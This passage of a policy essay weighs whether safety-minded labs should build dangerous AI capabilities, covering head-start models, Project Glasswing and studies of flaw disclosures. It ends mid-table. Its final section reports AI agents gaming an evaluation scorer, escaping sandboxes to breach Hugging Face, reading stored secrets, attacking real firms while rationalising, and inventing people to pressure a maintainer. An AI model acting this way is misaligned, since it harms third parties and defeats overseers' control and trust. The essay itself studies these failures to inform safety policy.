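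Happe and colleagues are more pessimistic and think hacking agents favour attackers in the short term. They point out that researchers who publish such agents often say they are preparing defenders and that their prototypes are too weak for real crime. As the underlying models improve, that reassurance stops being true, and the published software becomes more dangerous even if its author changes nothing.

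They also describe cURL, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. The project used to pay people who reported security flaws, and about 15% of the reports were genuine. In 2025 AI-written nonsense drove that share down to 5%, and in early 2026 the project stopped paying. The reports then got much better, and the maintainers now spend hours a day reading good ones. Better AI solved the problem of false reports, but it gave the maintainers more real flaws to fix. If defenders don't have enough people to check and fix flaws, finding more flaws sooner won't protect anyone until the defenders get more help.

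*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It cites 23 simulated contests between attacking and defending agents, in which the defenders patched 54.3% of the flaws and the attackers broke in through 28.3%. But when the defenders also had to keep the system running and stop every intrusion, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Twenty-three contests are too few to show that the two sides were equal, although the paper calls the result an equilibrium. The defending agents also didn't have to wait for millions of users to install their patches.

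The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the balance between attackers and defenders as uncertain and says it depends partly on choices about access, research funding and standards. For example, operators of critical services can't easily adopt an AI tool until someone has shown that it is reliable, whereas an attacker can use one that often fails. So even when both sides have the same model, attackers may be able to use it sooner.

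### Commey's model of a head start

Commey, unlike Landolt and colleagues, assumes that attackers can find a substitute for the laboratory's model on their own. While the laboratory restricts access, sophisticated adversaries, such as spy agencies, find substitutes at a rate of *λS* per year, and defenders whom the laboratory left out find them at a rate of *λD*. The average wait is one divided by the rate, so Commey's illustrative values of *λS* = 0.95 and *λD* = 0.70 give average waits of about 12.6 months for adversaries and 17 months for defenders.

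Commey then calculates how long each group can expect to have the capability, weighting earlier years more heavily. If *ρ* is the rate at which later years lose weight, a group with rate *λ* gets *λ*/[*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*)] weighted years. With Commey's *ρ* of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 and defenders 1.90. A higher *λ* always gives more time, so restriction favours adversaries in access time exactly when their rate, *λS*, is greater than the defenders' rate, *λD*. This could easily happen, because a spy agency can steal or distill a model, while a small hospital has to wait until somebody offers it one.

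Even if defenders are less likely than adversaries to find a substitute, the laboratory should not necessarily release the model to everyone. With the same rates, a year of restriction leaves an adversary with a 61% chance of having a substitute and a defender with a 50% chance. Immediate release would raise both to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for the adversary and 50 for the defender. But if the model is at least 29% more useful for attack than for defence, the adversary gains more. Release is also irreversible, and it helps petty criminals, who would have had little chance of finding a substitute.

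To see how these considerations balance, Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Release the weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Give selected defenders a head start, then release the weights | 31.3% |
| Keep access restricted | 18.3% |
| Release the weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These figures depend on which assumptions Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. Keeping access restricted was best in 7.7% of combinations with a narrower range of assumptions and in 32.3% with a wider range. The model is more useful for showing what someone would need to measure than for choosing a policy.

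The part that bears most directly on Mythos Preview is the chance that a head start works. Suppose selected defenders get the model now and everyone else gets it after a window of *τ* years. The defenders finish putting protection in place at a rate of *μ* per year. They have to finish before adversaries find a substitute and before the window closes. Proposition 5 of Commey's paper gives the probability of this as

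[*μ*/(*μ* + *λS*)] × [1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λS*)*τ*)].

The first bracket is the chance that the defenders would finish before the adversaries if there were no deadline. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the deadline. We can multiply them because, under Commey's assumptions, which side finishes first doesn't depend on when it finishes.

If defenders need three months on average (*μ* = 4) and the window is six months (*τ* = 0.5), then at *λS* = 0.95 the brackets are 0.808 and 0.916, and the chance of success is about 74%. If adversaries need only 5.5 months on average, the middle of the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured for open-weight models, then *λS* is 2.18, the brackets are 0.647 and 0.955, and the chance falls to about 62%. The lag is only a rough guide, since the time between two releases isn't the time a particular attacker needs.

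The next table applies the formula to faster and slower defenders.

| Average time to put protection in place | Six-month window, adversaries need 12.6 months | Six-month window, adversaries need 5.5 months | No public release, adversaries need 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 93% | 85% | 85% |
| 3 months | 74% | 62% | 65% |
| 1 year | 32% | 25% | 31% |
| 2 years | 18% | 14% | 19% |

When adversaries are quick, a longer window helps little. For defenders who need three months, withholding the model from the public permanently instead of for six months raises the chance of success from 62% to 65%. Shortening their work to one month raises it to 85%. A laboratory that wants its head start to succeed should therefore worry less about how long to withhold the model and more about whether its partners have enough people to write, test and install patches.

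Nobody has measured these rates. Three months is also optimistic, since it is the fastest average in Commey's main set of 2,048 combinations. His baseline is about five months, which gives a 60% chance of success against the slower adversaries. He lists six things researchers would have to measure, including how long adversaries need to find a substitute and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection.

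The formula also treats protection as all or nothing, although a company that has repaired 900 of 1,000 flaws is safer than one that has repaired none. It leaves out the possibility that patches don't work or that the chosen defenders leak the model.

Commey's formula takes the dangerous model as already built, so it leaves out any harm from building it, which matters for premise 1. Suppose the laboratory's own work shortened the adversaries' average wait from 12.6 months to 5.5. The chance of a successful head start would fall only from 74% to 62%, but the adversaries would also have the capability for seven months longer, which could do far more harm than the lower chance of success suggests. The laboratory could make excellent use of its head start and still leave people in more danger than if it had built nothing.

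Commey also warns against assuming that a company's preferred policy is best for everyone else. Restricting access protects subscription revenue and keeps customers dependent, whether or not it gives defenders useful time. A company that gives away its weights may also have selfish reasons, such as undercutting a competitor's product, so neither choice is good evidence of what would make the public safer.

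### Why a head start buys less in biology

A software company can write a patch in days and send it to millions of machines overnight. Many users are slow to install it, as WannaCry's victims were, but a determined organisation can protect itself quickly. Vaccines take much longer to test and distribute. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December, after trials on tens of thousands of people. By the end of 2021, roughly half the world's population had received a full course of a COVID-19 vaccine.

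That was very fast for a vaccine, but it still took about two years to get from sequencing the genome to vaccinating half the world. In the bottom row of the table, a six-month head start has only a 14% to 18% chance of success. Better AI might not help much, because designing the vaccine was already quick. Most of the delay came from testing, manufacturing and administering it.

The calculation may even overstate how much defenders gain. A software patch removes a flaw once everyone has installed it, but a vaccine works against only one disease or a few related ones, so an attacker could choose or make another. Defenders could make better use of a head start by preparing for many diseases at once, with stores of protective equipment, cleaner indoor air or systems that detect outbreaks early. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*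 (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) agrees that AI can help with detection and response, but says it could also make biological threats more sophisticated.

Amodei also thinks the attacker has the advantage in biology. A disease spreads by itself, whereas defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. The blog post *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* reports that researchers at RAND reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Amodei infers that the main protection for now has to be prevention, including filters that stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where he thinks enough investment could let defence keep up.

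Putting a filter on Claude is sensible, but it mainly protects people from Claude, which weakens the case for building the capability. The filter makes people safer than they would be without Claude only if other developers copy it or if customers would otherwise have used a less protected model. Amodei says some companies have adopted similar filters and others haven't. He worries that competition will tempt companies to drop them, since Anthropic's filters account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models.

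Biology also offers more protections that don't require a dangerous model. Companies that make DNA to order could check whether a customer is asking for part of a deadly virus. Amodei cites a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu, and he supports making checks compulsory. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND proposal to let only legitimate scientists use the biological data that would most help an attacker. Such limits could slow useful research.

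The critics' fourth premise is therefore stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. An important exception is that vaccine researchers often need to work with an existing disease, as the army's anthrax researchers did. Creating a more dangerous disease to prepare for it is much harder to defend, since the head start would probably be too short to protect many people.

### Protecting people without building

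Public institutes that test other people's models are the clearest alternative to building. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills on 23 July 2026, so governments and companies knew how well the model could attack a network four days before Moonshot released the weights. Neither institute had to build a model to provide this warning, and their results are more credible than a developer's because they have nothing to sell. But four days is little time to prepare, and the institutes couldn't make Moonshot delay the release.

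Evaluators placed inside companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026, could give an earlier warning because they might see a model during training, months before a public institute gets it. They also don't add another competitor to the race. However, they depend on the company for full access, and if the arrangement is voluntary, the company can end it when the findings become embarrassing. A legal right of access would solve much of that problem.

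Defenders can also use narrower tools. Woodward and Rogoyski describe two examples from before Mythos Preview. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a two-year contest for systems that could find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a serious flaw in the SQLite database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and the developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. *Certifying Ghosts* reports that in some tests a small model running on a company's own machines matched a leading model's defensive results.

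These tools show that defenders don't always need the most dangerous model, though the tools aren't completely separate from it. Big Sleep uses Google's general AI models, and the systems in DARPA's contest had to be able to exploit flaws as well as repair them. If general models get better at hacking, tools built on them probably will too. An institution might be able to build a small defensive tool safely, but someone still has to train the model it runs on.

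Other measures need no advanced AI. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-assisted attacks seen so far mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which organisations can fix now. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks flaws found with AI and passes the important ones to people who can act on them. Commey notes that the government has published no evidence that the clearing house speeds up repairs or reduces harm. Still, it addresses the shortage of human attention seen at cURL, and a more powerful model could make that shortage worse.

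Defenders could also benefit from a dangerous model without being given it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes that a government or company could keep a very capable model to itself and use it to attack other organisations with their permission, then tell them what to repair. A hospital would learn how a hostile state might break in, without ever having an account that someone could steal. This would greatly reduce the number of organisations holding the model, but it would also limit how many could get help, and someone would still have to build or buy the model.

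Testers and toolmakers do depend on somebody else having built the technology, which is the usual objection to all these alternatives, but they don't depend on any one developer. AISI could test Mythos Preview because Anthropic had built it, but it could also test GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2. Several companies are now building such models, so testers would still have work if one safety-oriented institution stopped. If every developer stopped, testers would have nothing to examine, but there would also be far less need for them.

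Anthropic's stronger point is that some safety research requires retraining a model or inspecting its internals, which an outsider can't do through an ordinary account. Open-weight models now make much of this possible, because anyone with the hardware can retrain and inspect them. They are some months behind the leading closed models, so researchers who rely on them will discover some dangers late. That delay could be serious if progress is fast, and researchers will lose this option if developers stop publishing weights, as Alibaba did with its latest Qwen model. But a delay of a few months is a much smaller setback than being unable to do the research at all.

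The consultants of 1946 feared that inspectors who never built anything would fall behind the people they were inspecting. AISI has avoided this so far, and developers cite its tests, though it relies on those developers for early access. It can't decide who gets a new model first. Only the developer, or a government with power over the developer, can do that, and having that control is the best remaining reason for a safety-oriented institution to build models itself.

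## What restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview did for software defence

Anthropic used its control over Claude Mythos Preview to give a few large companies a head start, and those companies publish many of the flaws they repair. Their records are good evidence of whether they found more flaws and fair evidence of how fast they repaired them. The records are much weaker evidence of whether anyone was attacked less, which is the question that matters most for premise 3.

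### Who got the model

All twelve launch partners of Project Glasswing have their headquarters in the United States. Together they make many of the operating systems, browsers, cloud services and network devices that other organisations rely on. They could use Mythos Preview on their own code and on open-source software, and many had been doing so for several weeks before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. Anthropic didn't name the 40 or so other organisations that got access. IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined the project. Besides the usage credits, Anthropic committed $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

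On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Companies in China and Russia could not join. Anthropic does not offer its services in either country, and in September 2025 it had also barred companies anywhere that are majority-owned from countries it does not serve. Independent security researchers, who look for flaws in other people's software, often for a reward, did not get access either.

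### What Mosk compared

The best direct evidence on the programme's effects is a study published in November 2026 by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London. It deserves some caution because it is a single-author preprint.

Mosk took all 176,384 flaws published from January 2024 to October 2026 in the international list of publicly disclosed software flaws (the CVE list). He added 720 that appear only in China's national database and worked out whose products each flaw affected. He then compared 13 firms with access (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six months after it.

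The method compares growth rates. If the partners' disclosures tripled while those of the Chinese firms rose by half, the estimated effect of access would be a doubling. This works only if both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without Glasswing. Mosk found no significant divergence before the partners got the model, and no effect when he treated the launch as if it had happened a year earlier. He also looked for signs that the Chinese authorities had started withholding flaws in 2026, which would have exaggerated the effect, and found none.

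The Chinese firms are still an odd match for Microsoft and Google. Five companies, including the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two thirds of the Chinese flaws. China also has stricter disclosure rules, but these had not changed since 2021 and so should not distort a comparison of growth rates. A bigger problem is that the Chinese firms relied on weaker domestic models, while Glasswing partners could use every other American model as well as Mythos Preview. Mosk therefore also compared the partners with 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. He ended that comparison in May because some of these firms may have joined the programme in June.

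| Comparison | Period | Estimated effect on disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | 120% more |
| Chinese firms, with more weight on partners that publish many flaws | Same | 210% more |
| Chinese firms, after allowing for Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | 60% more |
| Large non-Chinese firms | October 2025 to May 2026 | 40% more |

Mosk's main result is the 120% increase, which amounts to about 36 additional flaws per firm per month, from a starting point of 29. Flaws that could do the most damage rose by about 150%, and those that an attacker could exploit over a network without a password roughly doubled. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing check on who may open a file, also doubled, so the increase wasn't limited to crashes.

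The lower rows suggest that Mythos Preview accounts for only part of the 120%. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 to the public in February, and the partners' disclosures began to outpace those of the Chinese firms soon afterwards. Allowing for this halves the estimated effect of Mythos Preview. That reduction may be too large, because the calculation attributes the whole of March to Opus 4.6, even though partners were already using Mythos Preview that month.

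The 40% may also be too low, because some firms in the comparison group probably had the model. Mosk counts Cloudflare among the 26 firms without access, but Anthropic cites it as a partner that had found 2,000 bugs by late May. Oracle may also have had the model. It was not a launch partner, but its disclosures rose from 28 a month before the launch to 67 in April and May and 719 from June to September, more than Microsoft's or Google's. Either Oracle was one of the organisations that Anthropic did not name, or it achieved the largest increase in Mosk's data with other tools. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the list of organisations with access.

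### Who found the additional flaws

If access to Mythos Preview caused the increase, the partners' own security teams should have found most of the additional flaws. The number they found rose eightfold, from about 4 to 32 per firm per month. But the number reported by outsiders tripled from about 18 to 54, a larger absolute increase. It is unknown who found the rest.

Outsiders include other organisations, so some of these reports may come from Anthropic or from one partner examining another's code. But reports from individuals with no known employer, who had no access to Mythos Preview, also tripled. They may have been using public AI models, or the publicity may have led more people to look for flaws. Mosk says most of the external increase came from people who had not been credited with finding a flaw in 2024.

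He also followed 7,237 outside researchers who had been active in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than if they had followed the trend of researchers without that specialism. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms, and they were no less likely to be active in a given month. If the programme caused this shift, it may have indirectly helped companies without access, because experienced researchers started examining their code instead.

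The shift is small, though. For researchers who had done most of their work on the partners' code, it amounts to about one fewer flaw in that code every two years, and part of it may continue a decline that began in 2025. The partners also did not run short of outside help, because total reports to them from people already active in 2024 roughly doubled.

### Whether repairs kept up

The partners took no longer than before to repair flaws, though a company that finds twice as many might take twice as long. Mosk measured this with records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' reports to software makers and notes when each fix comes out. The figures make a slowdown of more than about 13% unlikely. Groups that distribute the Linux operating system also passed on fixes for the partners' flaws as quickly as before, typically within a day.

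These figures leave out flaws that are waiting to be fixed. If a company fixes its usual number promptly and puts the rest in a queue, its published record looks just as good as if there were no queue. Anthropic's figures suggest a long queue. Anthropic reported that by 22 May it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades on the standard scale. Mosk's main estimate implies that the 13 firms together disclosed only about 470 additional flaws a month, of all severities.

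Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs by late May, about 400 of them serious, but Mosk's data contain no published flaws in its products for April and May. Cloudflare may still have fixed many of them quickly. A company that runs its software on its own machines can repair a flaw without telling customers to install anything, so it has less reason to publish. Public records therefore leave out some bugs that have been fixed, as well as some that are still waiting for a fix.

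Anthropic gives more detail on its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects. The figures are again from 22 May.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported, all severities | 23,019 |
| Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| Turned out to be real | 1,587 |
| Turned out to be real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to the maintainers as high or critical | 530 |
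| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the flaws that people checked were real, but only 62% were as severe as the model had estimated. If the partners' total of 10,000 serious flaws rests on similar unchecked ratings, the true number could be much lower. Anthropic does not explain how each partner checked the flaws it found.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data". The short time since the launch explains much of this, because only six weeks had passed and maintainers usually have 90 days to repair a flaw before its finder publishes the details. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. However, Anthropic admits that the model was adding to an overloaded system, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.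 Infosecurity Magazine reported only 217 public fixes after seven months, which suggests that time alone did not solve the problem.

Repairs went much faster where a company owned the code and employed the people to fix it. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale. This fits Commey's head-start model, in which extra staff to write and install patches helped more than a longer period of exclusive access. Anthropic drew the same lesson in June, when it said it would shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

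A long queue of unrepaired flaws is also dangerous because its contents could leak. The NSA lost control of EternalBlue when few outsiders knew about the flaw it exploited. A company with hundreds of such flaws on file has hundreds of similar secrets to protect, and Mythos Preview's reports include working exploits.

Even a published patch protects only those who install it, and neither Mosk nor Anthropic measured how many people did.

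### The share exploited and the number exploited

The result most favourable to Anthropic is an estimated fall in attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the flaws in the partners' software within a month of publication. Mosk estimates that this share then fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. When he compared the partners with large non-Chinese firms, he found no change in the number of flaws exploited.

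Both can be true because the partners were publishing many more flaws. If a company publishes 100 flaws and attackers exploit 1.4 of them on average, the share exploited is 1.4%. If it publishes 280 and attackers still exploit 1.4, the share falls to 0.5%, but the company's customers suffer as many attacks as before.

If the number of exploited vulnerabilities stayed the same, disclosures would have to multiply by about 2.8 for the exploited share to fall from 1.4% to 0.5%. Mosk estimates that disclosures multiplied by 2.2 over the whole period, or by 3.1 with more weight on the largest publishers. The required figure lies between these estimates, so growth in disclosures could explain the whole fall, and the lower share is no evidence that attackers did less damage. Mosk agrees that it "reflects dilution".

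In August 2026, for example, Microsoft repaired 418 flaws, one of which (0.24%) attackers were already exploiting (Marinho, 2026, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026*). Mosk's data show about 100 Microsoft flaws a month before Glasswing, so a single exploited flaw would then have been about 1% of the total.

The finding that the number did not change is also uncertain, because the comparison with large non-Chinese firms stops in May and so covers only two months after the launch. In two months, the partners would normally publish about 13 flaws that attackers exploit within three months. Mosk's best estimate is a fall of about a third, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 68% to a rise of 38%, so the programme may have prevented many attacks, prevented none, or even led to a few more.

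He couldn't get a better answer from the Chinese firms, because outsiders detect attacks on their products slowly. The first evidence of an attack on a Chinese product typically appears 175 days after the flaw becomes public, compared with the same day for the partners' products. In the whole comparison, attackers' victims or investigators knew of only eight flaws in Chinese products within three months.

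Mosk found no surge in attacks even though many more flaws were published, and his figures make a doubling unlikely. The extra publications could have helped attackers, because publishing a flaw tells them where to look. The additional flaws also looked as dangerous as earlier ones, according to a widely used scoring system that predicts which flaws attackers will exploit, and researchers published ready-made exploit code for about the same proportion of them. One possible reason attacks did not surge is that attackers have limited time and already had enough flaws to choose from. That could change with models that write exploits cheaply, and until late August attackers could not download one that rivalled Mythos Preview.

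### What the fall in zero-days adds

Zero-days are flaws that attackers are already exploiting when the public learns of them. They matter more than other flaws because the victims have no patch to install. They are also the best test of whether defenders are finding flaws before attackers do. If Mythos Preview helped the partners do that, attackers should have had fewer flaws left to use.

Mosk estimates that the partners' flaws became about 70% less likely to be zero-days when compared with those of Chinese firms, and about 60% less likely when compared with those of the large non-Chinese firms. The objection to the fall in the overall share applies here too. Companies often learn of a zero-day because somebody notices an attack. The flaws they find by searching their own code are rarely zero-days, because attackers usually aren't using them yet. Adding hundreds of these flaws to the total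 lowers the proportion of zero-days almost automatically, even if attackers use as many as before.

Mosk makes this objection himself. In his view, the results show that AI found flaws nobody was exploiting yet, but not that attackers would otherwise have exploited any of them. To show that, he would need to see a fall in the number of zero-days, and the number did not change. But he writes in his abstract that frontier AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them", which a hurried reader could take to mean that AI prevented attacks.

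The unchanged number doesn't show that the programme failed, either. The partners had about four zero-days a month, so we would expect about eight in April and May. If Mythos Preview had prevented three of them, the drop could have been due to chance. Attackers had also probably developed most of that spring's exploits before the launch, and finding new flaws in April could not stop attacks that had already begun. A benefit would appear later, as a lasting fall in the partners' zero-days that similar firms without access did not share. By then, however, so many firms may have comparable models that no comparison group remains.

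### Whether the model or the money did it

Epoch AI (2026) made a separate count from the same public list as Mosk, but covered a different set of organisations and included only flaws of high or critical severity. The 21 organisations it covered published about 1,550 such flaws in June and 2,500 in July. Their highest monthly total before the announcement of Mythos Preview was about 490.

Epoch AI's total confirms that the increase was large and included serious flaws. It can't confirm Anthropic's figure of 10,000, because it counts flaws that organisations have published, while Anthropic counts flaws that they have found. It also doesn't isolate the effect of access, because the 21 organisations include Samsung, SAP and others that were not launch partners, and there is no comparison group. Epoch AI notes that part of the increase may come from greater interest in looking for bugs.

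Greater interest is a serious alternative explanation, because Glasswing gave its partners up to $100 million in credits as well as a new model. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better than its predecessors at writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget was uncertain. The start-up AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised.

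The cURL project was a hard test because its maintainers had reportedly already searched their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. At Mozilla, by contrast, Mythos Preview led to more than ten times as many repairs as Opus 4.6 had two versions earlier. The two results are compatible if earlier tools had already found most of cURL's flaws. But Anthropic doesn't say whether Mozilla put the same effort into each search.

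This matters for premise 4 because, if the partners could have found most of these flaws by spending $100 million on models already on sale, they didn't need Anthropic to build a more dangerous one. Mosk's estimates suggest that Mythos Preview added something beyond Opus 4.6, but he could not observe how much each firm spent. A better test would give two teams the same budget and the same code, one with each model, and count the real flaws each found. Mythos Preview would probably do somewhat better. Epoch AI thinks it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious, and both save time for the people who repair them.

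### The costs of choosing who is protected

The programme left out many of the people who had been finding flaws in the partners' software. Before the launch, individual researchers had found at least 34% of the partners' published flaws, and the partners' own teams at least 13%. Anthropic had a reason to start with the companies, which can fix the flaws they find and are easier to vet than thousands of individuals. It later opened a separate route for security professionals through its verification programme.

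Most organisations that need protection are not software giants. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but only about 200 organisations then had Mythos Preview or were about to get it. Many others benefit indirectly when Microsoft or Google repairs a product they use, but those repairs don't fix software written specially for a hospital. Anthropic could not simply have admitted everyone, because each new organisation gave outsiders another way to get in, as the Discord group did.

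Secrecy makes the choice hard to judge. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, applauded the companies at the launch for "proactively sharing information", MeriTalk reported. But the public doesn't know who most of the participants are or what most of them found. Keeping an unrepaired flaw secret protects the software's users. There is less reason to withhold the list of participants, although doing so might make them harder to target, and without it researchers such as Mosk can't measure what the programme achieved.

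Partners outside the United States also depend on the American government. In June, the month Anthropic extended Glasswing to more than 15 countries, a government order led it to withdraw its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and public bodies in allied countries had no contractual remedy. A power company that had reorganised its security work around such a model would have had to go back to its old tools within days.

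Mosk compares the exclusion of Chinese and Russian firms to an export control, except that a private company imposed it. But its effects don't follow national borders. People in China who use Windows or an iPhone get the same patches as everyone else, while an American with a router from TP-Link, one of the Chinese firms in his study, gets no benefit from Mythos Preview's searches.

There is still a good argument for excluding Chinese firms. Chinese rules require a company to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about a flaw in its products within two days, which is rarely long enough to write a patch and get people to install it. If Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to Chinese firms, the Chinese state could have received a steady supply of unpatched flaws. If Anthropic instead kept the model to itself, searched those firms' products and sent them the results, as it does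 for open-source projects, the firms would still have to report each flaw, and the ministry could learn of it while the products were still vulnerable.

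## Accidents and weakened commitments at the institutions themselves

An institution that loses control of its own system during a test can cause harm even if the dangerous capability never reaches anyone else. Such an accident isn't proliferation, but it is still a reason against building the system.

The risk of an accident at the institution itself matters even when others would have built the technology anyway, because each additional developer runs its own tests, which can go wrong. Suppose, to use a made-up figure, that each developer independently has a 10% chance per year of a serious accident. With five developers, the chance of at least one accident in a year is 41%, and a sixth developer raises it to 47%.

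The case for building dangerous capabilities also depends on the institution staying committed to safety. A laboratory that set out to be careful may have become an ordinary competitor by the time it has a dangerous capability.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release, could attack software. It had switched off the usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and ran them in sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents running on these models got onto the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

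The scale surprised even specialists. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. But METR, an American nonprofit that assesses AI models for dangerous abilities, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Many had been given an impossible test task and looked for a way to cheat. They could already produce the right answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had got them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part.

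OpenAI had several chances to stop the break-in. One of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' messages, but they decided the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over an internal system and shut it down, then resumed testing two days later. OpenAI also had software that reads models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these tests, where the models were least restrained. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the software would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the break-in. That warning would probably have been enough to prevent it.

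Hugging Face detected the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models four days later. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The agents also attacked OpenAI itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They may also have exposed some of OpenAI's internal research systems to the internet. Breaches like these don't spread a capability by themselves, but they make theft easier, so an accident can lead to proliferation.

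Controlled release could not have prevented the incident, because the harm came before release. The research model did most of the damage, and OpenAI had no plan to give it to defenders, so they gained no head start that might have offset the harm. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The warning has some value, but Hugging Face suffered part of the harm.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

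After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations since April. Irregular, an AI security firm, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left the environments connected.

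In the first case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed during the hour or so it was available. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's systems. The third model, which Anthropic had not released, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything.

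Anthropic at first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models. It argued that Claude had some reason to treat what it found as a simulation, and it was encouraged by the newest model's decision to stop.

In September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation after replaying parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real. Mythos 5 still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The unreleased model kept attacking in most replays, so its earlier decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless about the consequences. It also admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

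The company had by then found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still did so about 30% of the time.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a correction that made it look worse. The correction, posted on 31 August, also blamed the models' reasoning and recklessness. But for about a month before then, the public had only the more flattering account, which outsiders could not check because Anthropic held nearly all the records.

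### An accident at a body that only tests

AISI does not build frontier models, but it also had an accident that month. Between 25 and 28 July it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided.

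AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure what a capable attacker could do, so no agent escaped from a sandbox. It admitted that it had accepted this risk with weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Its staff ended all the runs within about an hour of the alert.

This weakens one of the critics' alternatives to building, because an institution that only tests dangerous models can still cause an accident with them, as the Pirbright site did with a virus it had not created. The risk is probably smaller, since a tester creates no new models and runs far fewer experiments than a company that trains models continuously. But if inspectors also need the containment of a builder, the 1946 consultants' choice between inspecting and building looks less stark.

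The three institutions took very different lengths of time to find out what had happened.

| Institution | First break-in or unauthorised action | When it found out | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
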